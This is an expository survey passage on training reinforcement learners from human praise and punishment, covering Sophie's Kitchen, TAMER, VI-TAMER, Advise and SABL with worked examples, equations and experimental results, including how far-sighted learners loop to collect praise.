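Each of the two explanations for the positive bias suggested a change to the game. If players were using rewards to motivate Sophie, giving them a separate way to encourage it should make the ordinary rewards more balanced. Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article *Teachable robots* includes an experiment in which players could aim a reward at Sophie itself instead of the kitchen in general. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary, this evened out the amounts of positive and negative reward. The result fits the idea that some of the extra praise was meant as encouragement.

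If, on the other hand, players had given up on punishment because it seemed to do nothing, Sophie ought to react to it at once. In an early manuscript also titled *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal acknowledged that there are good reasons for a Q-learner to react slowly, since responding too strongly to any one reward makes it explore badly. But they argued that a reward from a well-meaning teacher deserves more weight. In the new version, whenever Sophie received a reward below −0.25, it lowered its estimate as usual and then reversed its last action if it could. It could put down what it had picked up or turn back to where it had been facing, but it could not take the eggs back out of the bowl.

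In the corridor example, suppose the learner steps left from cell 2 to cell 1 and the trainer gives −0.5. A plain Q-learner lowers its value estimate for stepping left in cell 2, but the punishment gives it no information about what to do in cell 1. With the undo rule, the learner immediately steps back to the right, so the −0.5 serves both as a reward, which changes the learner's estimates, and as an instruction to go back.

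Ninety-seven people trained one version or the other online. With the undo rule, the average number of failed attempts fell from 6.9 to 4.4, and the number of actions before the first successful cake fell by 21%. The total number of actions in training fell by 12%, but this drop was not statistically significant at the usual level. Fewer failures would be especially valuable for a physical robot, which repeated failures might break.

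The improvement does not prove that people mean "undo that" when they punish, because turning back after a mistake keeps a learner near states it has already found to be safe, which could help whatever the trainer meant. Thomaz's results cover learning performance rather than the balance of praise and blame, so they don't show whether players began to punish more once Sophie responded. MacQuarrie does report that players felt less ignored.

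Thomaz gave disapproval almost the opposite meaning for another robot, Leonardo. This furry robot with an expressive face learned tasks such as switching on a set of buttons. After each attempt, it leaned forward with its ears raised to prompt the trainer for feedback. If she said "good", Leonardo became more confident in its current idea of the goal. If she said "not quite", it stayed at that point in the task, waited for her to lead it through the remaining steps, and then learned from the completed task as a new example. Sophie would have responded to disapproval by undoing its last step. Thomaz thought that a capable learner would need both responses, but neither robot could tell which one its trainer wanted.

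## TAMER and the problem of learners that collect praise in circles

Sophie's learning algorithm passed part of each reward back to the actions that led up to it, as it would with points in a game. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, left this step out. Their system, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), takes the action for which it predicts the best feedback, regardless of what might follow.

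### Predicting the trainer

A trainer who sees a mistake needs a moment to react, and a fast learner has moved on by the time she presses the key. Knox and Stone assumed that each signal refers to a single recent action, and they described the trainer's delay by a probability density, $f$. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the signal and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it receives the share

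$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action. The shares add up to 1.

In Mountain Car, one of Knox and Stone's two test tasks, the learner has to rock a car back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. The learner acts about every 150 milliseconds, and they treated all feedback delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, since nobody reacts that fast. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

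TAMER uses these shares to train a model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, of the feedback the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. Each signal serves as a label for the recent actions, and the model's predictions move towards it. This is supervised learning, the same kind of fitting that teaches a program to recognise handwriting from labelled examples. The learner then chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s,a)$$

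In most tasks a TAMER learner doesn't need to try actions at random, because if the trainer keeps punishing one action, the model will eventually predict less reward for it than for another. The model also generalises to states the trainer has never judged, and the learner can keep using it after she leaves. The 2009 version doesn't update the model when the trainer is silent, since she may have looked away or be satisfied. A trainer who responds less as the program improves, as Cobot's users did, therefore doesn't undo her earlier training.

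Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris and 19 trained it on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers had learners clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. An earlier learning method that Knox and Stone list for comparison cleared 5 lines at that stage and needed about 120 games to reach 50. TAMER learned faster, but a genetic algorithm eventually played far better, clearing more than 580,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve its play any further. In Mountain Car, TAMER did better than a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five episodes, after which the two were about level.

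### Why the learner can ignore the future

Knox and Stone had a good reason for setting $\gamma$ to 0. In chess, a coded reward arrives only at the end, and the learner has to find out which of its moves decided the game. A person watching can see at once that a move will lose the queen. If she presses the −1 key with that in mind, her signal already covers the move's long-term effects. A learner that also adds up the rewards she will give later counts some of the same consequences twice.

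On this argument, a trainer's +1 is more like a judgement than a reward to accumulate. Knox and Stone called it a "direct label" on recent behaviour, and pointed out that a function that labels every action already defines a policy, so the learner doesn't need to plan. TAMER can also be described as a reward maximiser with $\gamma = 0$, but Knox and Stone's reason for ignoring future rewards depends on what trainers mean by their feedback.

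The argument also assumes that the trainer can foresee the consequences. Knox and Stone left open what to do when some of the learner's behaviour is hidden from her, or when its results take a long time to appear. A myopic learner also makes more work for its trainer, who has to judge every part of the route.

### Walking back for more praise

In the corridor, where the trainer gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left, TAMER learns to walk straight to the goal.

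A learner that maximises the discounted sum of her feedback has a harder choice in cell 3. If it steps right, it earns 1 and the episode ends. If it first steps back to cell 2, returns to cell 3 and only then finishes, it earns

$$-0.5 + \gamma + \gamma^2$$

The detour pays if this is more than 1, that is, if $\gamma^2 + \gamma > 1.5$, which is true when $\gamma$ is above about 0.82. And if it pays once, it always pays, because the learner comes back to cell 3 and faces the same choice again. It therefore walks back and forth between cells 2 and 3 for ever. The value of doing so, starting from cell 3, is

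$$\frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

or about 2.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 24.6 at $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

To fix this by praising the last step more, the trainer would have to give it more than 24.6 at $\gamma = 0.99$, or 25 presses of the +1 key. At $\gamma = 1$ no finite reward is enough, because the learner can collect unlimited reward by staying in the corridor. Stronger punishment works better, because if she gives −1 for each step back, a lap between the two cells earns a total of zero before discounting, and the detour is worth less than 1 at any $\gamma$ below 1.

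Few trainers are likely to punish so consistently without being told to. Sophie's trainers had given more praise than blame, and Knox and Stone found the same in their own records. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose learners could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment. A realistic task also contains far more loops than the corridor does, and a single loop with net positive feedback, which Knox and Stone called a "positive circuit", can be enough to keep the learner from its goal.

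### What happened when the learner looked further ahead

When programmers write the reward function, they rarely set $\gamma$ below 0.9. Knox and Stone looked up the values in six earlier projects that used human reward, partly by writing to the researchers, and found a range from 0.7 to 0.99. Even the project at 0.99 was short-sighted in practice, because its time steps lasted only five milliseconds. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before. Knox and Stone suspected that positive reward cycles partly explained it, and tested this in two ways.

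Knox and Stone first gave each of the feedback models learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers to a reinforcement learner as a fixed reward function, and varied $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. Each learner had 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps. The car never reached the top in its last 500 attempts, the worst possible result, with all 19 models at $\gamma = 1$ and with 18 of them at $\gamma = 0.99$. The learners that did worst on the task usually collected the most predicted praise, as one would expect if they were going round in circles. Knox and Stone watched learners with five of the models at $\gamma = 1$, and all five were going round in circles. The learners at $\gamma = 1$ had often driven well early in training, before their performance collapsed.

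But these trainers had taught a myopic learner and might have responded differently to a far-sighted one. The other experiment therefore let people train learners with different discount factors from the start. Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to teach a robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps. Trainers pressed one key for reward and another for punishment, and repeated presses sent a stronger signal.

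The frog used a new algorithm, VI-TAMER. It learned a model of the trainer's feedback as TAMER does, but then treated the model's predictions as rewards and planned ahead with a map of the maze. To do this it used value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every cell:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The program swept through all 30 cells about 40 times per step, so the frog's behaviour was always close to optimal for its current feedback model. Poor planning was therefore unlikely to be the reason for any failure at the task.

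Knox and Stone randomly assigned each trainer a frog with $\gamma$ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training ended after the frog had found the water five times or taken 300 steps. Among the 42 trainers with usable data, success became rarer as $\gamma$ rose. The groups had only seven to ten people each, but the differences between $\gamma = 0$ and 0.9, and between 0 and 1, were statistically significant. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not.

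The researchers then checked each trainer's feedback for positive reward cycles and found at least one in 35 of the 42 cases (83%). Even among the trainers who gave more punishment than reward, half had created one. The cycles did no harm at $\gamma = 0$, because the frog considered only immediate reward, but they did a great deal of harm at high values of $\gamma$. In every group with failures, the frogs that never reached the water had received more reward, relative to punishment, than the frogs that did.

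Trainers also adapted to their learners. At $\gamma = 0$ they all gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer, whose frog had a $\gamma$ of 0.9, wrote that it barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. The amount of praise a trainer gives therefore depends partly on the algorithm. The shift doesn't prove that people had understood the problem, because far-sighted frogs also made more mistakes to punish. The adjustment was also too small to make most of the far-sighted frogs succeed.

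One could remove every positive cycle by subtracting enough from each signal to make it negative. The frog would then hurry to the water to stop the punishment. Knox and Stone rejected this idea because it works only if every way of ending an episode is a success. If the maze also contained a pit that ended the episode, the frog might jump into the pit if it was closer than the water.

### A goal that leads back to the start

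These results count against treating praise exactly like a coded reward, but they don't rule out far-sighted learning from praise. In the corridor, the learner avoids the goal because reaching it ends the praise. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, removed this penalty by treating the task as continuing. When the learner reaches the goal, it returns to the start, and the rewards it earns there also count towards its earlier actions.

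If a step right from cell 3 leads back to cell 1, a learner in the corridor can earn +1 at every step by always walking right, even though the trainer's feedback hasn't changed. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this gives a return of 100, compared with 24.6 for pacing between cells 2 and 3. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward in a continuing task raises the return of every policy by $c/(1-\gamma)$, for any $\gamma$ below 1, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. In a task that ends, adding a positive constant favours policies that take longer.

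Knox and Stone repeated the frog experiment with this one change and got usable data from 107 trainers. The frogs now did about equally well at every $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.99. Those at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, though not significantly higher than at the other values below 1. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward. Generous trainers no longer got worse results, and at $\gamma$ of 0.9 or less, the more successful frogs had received relatively more praise.

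A far-sighted learner might also learn the task's goal. To test this, Knox and Stone started the frogs that had learned the route well from each of ten cells off the route. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of 19 frogs found the water from all ten, and frogs with lower discount factors did so less often. They then blocked the route two cells before the water, so the frogs had to find another way. Nine of the 19 frogs at $\gamma = 0.99$ did, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7.

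The best evidence in these experiments for the reward-signal view is that some of the far-sighted frogs solved a problem their trainers had never shown them. The test with ten cells is less convincing than the one with the obstacle. A frog with a map of the maze could have returned to its usual route because it had received praise there, and then followed that route to the water. Knox and Stone also note that frogs with different discount factors may have had different amounts of practice in those ten cells. The obstacle made the usual route useless, but ten of the 19 frogs with a discount factor of 0.99 failed that test.

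### When the learner cannot plan everywhere

VI-TAMER could keep the value of every cell up to date because the maze had only 30. In a large task, a learner has to focus on the states it can soon reach, as many common reinforcement learning algorithms do. Knox and Stone built a version of the frog that planned this way by simulating possible 40-step walks from its current cell, and trained it at $\gamma = 0.99$ in the continuing maze. It took 272 steps on average to first find the water, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER.

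Generous feedback probably caused this too. All the values started at zero, and mostly positive feedback raised the values of the cells the frog had visited or considered. Cells further away still had a value of zero, so the frog tended to stay in familiar territory. The trainer could not correct this by praising steps near the water, because the frog never went there. Knox and Stone considered starting with high predictions to make it explore. But the frog would then spend a long time trying everything and ignoring its trainer, who might well conclude that it could not learn.

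With this limited planning, making the task continuing no longer clearly improved overall success. It helped more in Mountain Car, where Knox and Stone reused the 19 feedback models. At $\gamma = 0.99$, learners in the continuing version needed an average of 153 fewer steps per attempt than those in the version that ended at the goal, but they still did poorly at any $\gamma$ above 0.9. The best average, at $\gamma = 0.7$, was only about eight steps better than at $\gamma = 0$, a difference that could have been due to chance.

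In another experiment, the researchers added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was. VI-TAMER in the continuing task again performed best. When episodes ended at the pit or the water, however, the frog with limited planning was more likely than VI-TAMER to find the water ten times. Knox and Stone suspected that this was because it was worse at discovering positive reward cycles. If so, being worse at maximising reward helped the frog because its objective was wrong.

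They recommended using myopic learning in practical systems and studying far-sighted learning in continuing tasks. Their experiments used a small maze and a simple driving task, and they warned that other instructions or another way of giving feedback might change the results. Knox and Stone had also acknowledged in 2012 that "reward" might be the wrong word. They wrote that if learners generally did best at $\gamma = 0$, researchers might need a term that did not confuse human feedback with the reward of reinforcement learning.

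### Which extra rewards are safe

Many tasks already have a coded reward, and designers may want to add human feedback to speed up learning. Extra rewards had caused problems for programmers long before TAMER. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the standard example from 1998, in which a learner on a simulated bicycle received extra reward for making progress towards a goal. It rode in circles to collect that reward instead of going to the goal.

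The next year, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. They proved that one can add any reward of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policy is best. The potential, $\Phi$, is a function that gives each state a number, much as a map gives each place a height. Apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of change is safe for every task. To see why this form works, add up the extra reward along a route from $s_0$ to $s_n$, discounting it as usual. The potentials of all the states in between cancel, which leaves

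$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A learner that climbs a hill and comes back down therefore has to give back what it gained on the way up.

Suppose the corridor has a coded reward of −0.1 per step and $\gamma = 1$, so that the best policy is to walk straight to the goal. Let the potential be minus the number of steps remaining, which is −3 in cell 1 and 0 at the goal. The extra reward is then +1 for moving one cell right and −1 for moving one cell left. It totals 3 on any route from cell 1 to the goal, so it cannot make a detour worthwhile. But with the trainer's +1 and −0.5, each lap between cells 2 and 3 earns 0.5 in feedback and loses 0.2 in coded reward, so the learner gains 0.3 per lap and never finishes.

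Ordinary praise is unlikely to have the safe form. A trainer would have to take away exactly as much reward when the learner retreats as she gave when it advanced, and do so for every possible loop. She would also have to keep the same potential throughout training, because the 1999 proof assumes that $\Phi$ is fixed. Later work has extended the result to potentials that change over time, as Bahrpeyma notes, but the extra reward must still be a difference between potentials.

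Potential-based feedback would also be useless to a far-sighted learner with no coded reward. Without that reward, all policies start out equally good, and they remain so because such feedback does not change their ranking. A trainer who is the only source of reward needs her feedback to change which policy is best. The theorem therefore helps when human feedback is a hint about a task that someone has already specified, but not when the feedback has to define the task.

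### Adding praise to the reward, or using it to choose

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) compared eight ways to use a trained TAMER model alongside a coded reward. They considered the two signals complementary. Human feedback contains a lot of information about each action, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. A coded reward defines the task exactly, but may give the learner almost no guidance until the end of the task.

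The most direct method adds the predicted feedback to the coded reward, $R$:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + w\,\hat{H}(s,a)$$

Another method, action biasing, leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates $Q$ from the coded reward only, and uses the trainer's predicted feedback when it chooses what to do:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + w\,\hat{H}(s,a)\,\big]$$

In both cases Knox and Stone reduced the weight $w$ by 2% after each episode, so after 100 episodes it had fallen to about 13% of its original value. The trainer's influence was strong when the learner knew little and faded as the learner gained experience.

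They tested the methods on Mountain Car, using one feedback model from a typical trainer and one from the best of the 19. Both methods could do better than reinforcement learning alone, but action biasing earned the most coded reward over 500 episodes with either model. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and one other of the eight methods earned more than a learner that simply followed TAMER. The other method let TAMER choose the action with a probability that fell over time. Neither changes the rewards from which the learner estimates $Q$, so a positive cycle in the trainer's feedback may lead the learner round the loop for a while, but the praise will not make the learner value the loop.

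Knox and Stone also tried to make the feedback safe in the way Ng and colleagues had described, using the highest predicted feedback in each state as that state's potential. Of the eight methods, this one influenced learning the least. Knox and Stone inferred that trainers' feedback mostly reflects how the actions available in a state compare, and contains little information about which states are better to be in. But the trainers had been teaching TAMER, which does not use such information, and they may have adapted their feedback accordingly. The potential-based method also lacked the gradually decreasing weight that the most successful methods shared, so the comparison was not entirely fair.

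In all these tests, the trainer had finished before reinforcement learning began. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, let her give feedback at any time. The new algorithm therefore had to adjust the weight of her predicted feedback from moment to moment and for each state and action. In further experiments, using the feedback to influence the choice of action again worked better than using it to change what the learner learns from its rewards.

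TAMER depended on features its designers chose by hand, such as descriptions of the stack of blocks in Tetris. In 2018, Deep TAMER replaced these with a deep neural network, so people could train a learner to play an Atari game from screen images. It kept TAMER's rule of taking the action with the highest predicted feedback.

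## Advise and SABL, which treat feedback as a label on an action

Knox and Stone got their best results when the trainer's feedback influenced the choice of action without changing the coded reward. But they still stored the feedback as a number, so someone had to decide how large a number "good" should be and how quickly its influence should fade. *Policy Shaping*, a 2013 paper by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, proposed a way to avoid both decisions. Its algorithm, Advise, treats "right" and "wrong" as statements about which action is best and calculates how much to trust them. Two of the five authors, Charles Isbell and Andrea Thomaz, had earlier worked on Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen, respectively.

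### From labels to a probability

Advise describes the trainer by a single number, her consistency $C$, which is the probability that a label she gives agrees with the best policy. Suppose she has called an action "right" $r$ times and "wrong" $w$ times. If the action is optimal, the probability of those labels is proportional to $C^r(1-C)^w$. If it is not, the probability is proportional to $(1-C)^r C^w$. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

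$$P(\text{optimal}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}, \qquad d = r - w$$

Only the surplus $d$ of "right" over "wrong" labels counts. At $C = 0.8$, each "right" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so a surplus of three gives odds of 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.98. At $C = 0.5$, each label is as likely to be incorrect as correct, so the probability stays at one half however many labels the trainer gives.

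The action-signalling learner that Ho and colleagues described six years later makes the same calculation. If its signals are +1 and −1, the two learners are identical when $\lambda = \ln\frac{C}{1-C}$, which is about 1.39 at $C = 0.8$. Praise has diminishing returns in both. At that value of $C$, the third "right" raises the probability from 0.94 to 0.98, and the tenth barely changes it. A learner that adds up rewards gains as much from the tenth +1 as from the first, apart from discounting.

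Griffith and colleagues usually assumed that the trainer has one best action in mind for each state. A "wrong" for one action is then evidence for the others, and the probability of action $a$ becomes

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\,d_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} d_j}$$

In cell 2 of the corridor, two "right" labels for stepping right and one "wrong" label for stepping left also give odds of 64 to 1, because the "wrong" label for the left step counts as much as a third "right" label for the right step.

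### Weighing the trainer against experience

Advise works alongside a learner that receives a coded reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. By drawing many samples from these distributions and counting how often each action has the highest value, the learner obtains its own probabilities, $\pi_R$, that each action is best. It then multiplies the two opinions and rescales the result:

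$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a)\,\pi_F(s,a)$$

Suppose experience in cell 2 has misled the learner into giving "left" a probability of 70%. With the trainer's 64 to 1 in favour of "right", the combined probability of stepping right is about 96%. If the trainer's consistency, $C$, were only 0.55, the same three labels would give odds of about 1.8 to 1, and the learner would still lean left, with a probability of 56%. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, one reviewer of *Policy Shaping* complained that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable. The authors replied that each distribution already carries its own uncertainty. In this example, the lower value of $C$ reduces the labels' influence on the combined probability.

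Like Knox and Stone's action biasing, Advise does not change the coded reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes rewards added to the coded reward from "reward-adjacent guidance", which describes Advise well.

### Tests with a simulated trainer

Griffith and colleagues used a program instead of a human trainer in their experiments. It labeled actions using a list of the best action in every state, and the researchers controlled how often it gave feedback and how often its labels were correct. The learners played Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid with one ghost and two food pellets, and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards.

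Advise was compared with three other methods. One was reward shaping, which adds the feedback to the coded reward. The other two, action biasing and control sharing, had performed best in Knox and Stone's tests. Control sharing sometimes uses the feedback alone to choose the action. The table gives the reward each method earned over 300 games, on a scale where 0 means no improvement on reinforcement learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible.

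| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| After 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| After half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
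| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| After every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

Advise came first in six of the eight comparisons. It did better in Pac-Man with 55% correct labels because it almost ignored the nearly useless labels, while the other methods followed them and did worse than they would have done without feedback. When labels were rare or unreliable, reward shaping also had the familiar problem that its learners could end up in endless loops. In Pac-Man, they moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came close. In Frogger, the researchers had to reduce the reward for a "right" label to 1 to prevent such loops.

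The comparison favored Advise, though. Griffith and colleagues gave it each trainer's true consistency, but tuned the other methods for a perfect trainer and kept those settings throughout. They acknowledged that other settings might have done better, and a further test with action biasing confirmed that the best setting depends on the trainer. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 for each "right" helped when 80% of the labels were correct but badly hurt performance when 55% were, where a reward of 0 worked best. Part of Advise's lead may therefore come from being given the trainer's reliability rather than from how it interpreted the feedback.

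They answered that consistency transfers between tasks more easily than the size of a reward. They enlarged Frogger to a 6 × 6 grid with four cars, which gave 33,360 states, and kept all the settings the same. Advise still helped, but the other three methods had almost no effect, because learning took longer and their influence faded too early. Advise also tolerated some error in $C$. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games. Overconfidence is riskier when labels are rare, since the learner may never get a second label to correct a mistaken one.

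The games also fit the assumption of a single best action better than most tasks would, because the researchers subtracted 10 points from all but one of the actions when a state had several equally good ones.

### Twenty-six people and a biased oracle

Two years later, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method with 26 volunteers. They watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A Q-learner then played 1,000 games with the help of their labels. It assumed a consistency of 0.7 and judged each action separately, so several actions in the same state could be good. For comparison, a simulated trainer labelled the same recordings, approving any action that matched its own winning policy and rejecting the others. These were the average scores per game on two boards:

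| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated trainer to outperform the human volunteers. But it used only one winning strategy and punished moves that belonged to others, while people could approve of several strategies. The result is good evidence that ordinary people's labels are useful to Advise. It also shows that a simulated trainer with perfect knowledge of one solution can be a poor substitute for a person. The volunteers judged recordings, so the study does not show how they would have responded to a learner that changed as they taught it.

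On average, the volunteers were silent for 30% of the actions. Advise normally ignores silence, but the researchers also tried treating it as approval or disapproval. Treating it as approval worked better, even for people who had been told that silence would count against Pac-Man. This may be because people meant silence as approval, or because the learner benefited from any push towards the moves in the recorded games, which were better than random play. Consistent with the second explanation, labelling every recorded action "good" also worked better than labelling every one "bad". Cederborg and colleagues said they would need tasks with a different balance of good and bad actions to tell these explanations apart.

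### When silence is evidence

Many dog trainers give a treat when the dog gets something right and do nothing when it gets something wrong, so the lack of a treat implies a mistake. If a trainer only scolds, silence implies that the dog got it right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this difference into an algorithm called SABL, for "strategy-aware Bayesian learning".

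A learner that treats feedback as a quantity has no good way to score silence. *Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, considers the natural scheme of +1 for praise, −1 for punishment and 0 for silence. After a 0, the learner could repeat the action because 0 is better than −1, or try another because it might have earned +1. Which response is sensible depends on the trainer's habits, which the 0 does not encode.

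SABL describes those habits with three probabilities. The trainer first decides whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If she thinks it was correct, she stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise punishes it. This gives the exact likelihood of each response:

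| Response | If the action was correct | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^+)$ | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^+)$ |
| Punishment | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^-)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^-)$ |
| Silence | $(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$ | $\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$ |

A trainer might stay silent after 90% of the actions she thinks correct and 10% of those she thinks wrong, and misjudge 5% of actions. The probability of silence is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 after a correct action and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14 after a wrong one. Silence is therefore about 6 to 1 evidence that the action was correct. Praise is stronger evidence, at 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, but two silences after the same action are stronger still, at about 38 to 1.

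If the trainer swaps her habits, usually praising what she likes and ignoring what she dislikes, silence becomes 6 to 1 evidence against the action. If she is equally likely to be silent whether she likes the action or not, silence carries no information, as is always the case in Advise. Praise and punishment each have the same weight as evidence for all three trainers, because the factors for silence cancel.

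SABL starts by giving every action in every situation the same probability. After each response, it multiplies the probabilities by these likelihoods and rescales them, and it always takes the most probable action. With four possible actions, one silence from the trainer who ignores mistakes lowers the chosen action from 25% to about 5% and raises each of the others to about 32%, so SABL will try another action next time.

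### Inferring what a trainer's silence means

The adaptive version, I-SABL ("inferring SABL"), estimates a new trainer's $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ while it learns the task. Suppose praise has already shown that running left is correct when a rat appears on the left. If the trainer later says nothing when the learner runs left again in that situation, she probably stays silent when an action is correct. The learner can use that to interpret her silence in situations where it hasn't yet learned the correct action.

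I-SABL does this with expectation maximisation, a standard method for problems with hidden quantities. It begins with a guess at the target policy and works out how well each possible pair of silence rates fits the history under that guess. It uses the result to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the policy stops changing. For each situation, the improved guess is the action with the highest value of

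$$\alpha\,(n^+ - n^-) + \beta\, n^0$$

where $n^+$, $n^-$ and $n^0$ count how often praise, punishment and silence followed that action. The weight $\alpha$ is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight $\beta$ is positive if the trainer's silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval. If the learner were certain of the trainer in the example above, $\alpha$ would be about 2.9 and $\beta$ about 1.8, on a scale where each is the logarithm of the odds. The plain surplus that Advise uses is the special case in which $\beta$ is zero.

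### How people trained a dog to chase rats

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online with an animated dog in a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Trainers could reward or punish the dog with a key press, or do nothing, and could stop when they thought it had learned or never would. The dog's moves did not affect where the next rat appeared, so this was a one-step task without a route to learn or a loop to exploit.

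Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted the training sessions by whether people gave feedback more than half the time after correct actions and after wrong ones. Volunteers, many of them from dog-training forums, took part in the first two studies. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in three later ones, with the dog sometimes replaced by a robot, a snake or an arrow. These are the numbers of sessions, leaving out those in which the workers' learners got fewer than half the situations right:

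| Strategy | Usual response to correct actions | Usual response to wrong actions | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The large share of reward-focused volunteers partly reflects where the researchers recruited them. In the first study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to use this strategy. Among the paid workers, who earned a bonus if their learner got 90% of situations right, balanced feedback was far more common. The learner's appearance made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% when it was silent, but the groups were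 small and the difference could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that trainers differ, and that those who use silence consistently mean "wrong" by it much more often than "right".

Loftin and colleagues estimated that volunteer trainers gave the wrong signal 8.5% of the time and one group of paid workers 3.4%. Some people said they had mixed up the keys or pressed them too late. SABL allows for random errors but, unlike TAMER, does not model delay.

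### What the new learners gained

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two reward-maximising learners. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as a reward of 0, as Cobot did. SABL learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the TAMER-like learner and 19% for the Cobot-like one. It also needed significantly fewer steps to learn three quarters of the positions, and to learn all 12.

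This success is little evidence that interpreting silence helps. The researchers didn't know in advance how people would behave, so they set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, which made it ignore silence just as the TAMER-like learner did. Its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit signals. SABL used only the last key press after each action, so a trainer could correct a slip at once. The other learners added up all the presses and averaged the totals, so an accidental burst of praise would have affected them for longer. These learners were also simplified versions of TAMER and Cobot, without TAMER's ability to generalise from one situation to another.

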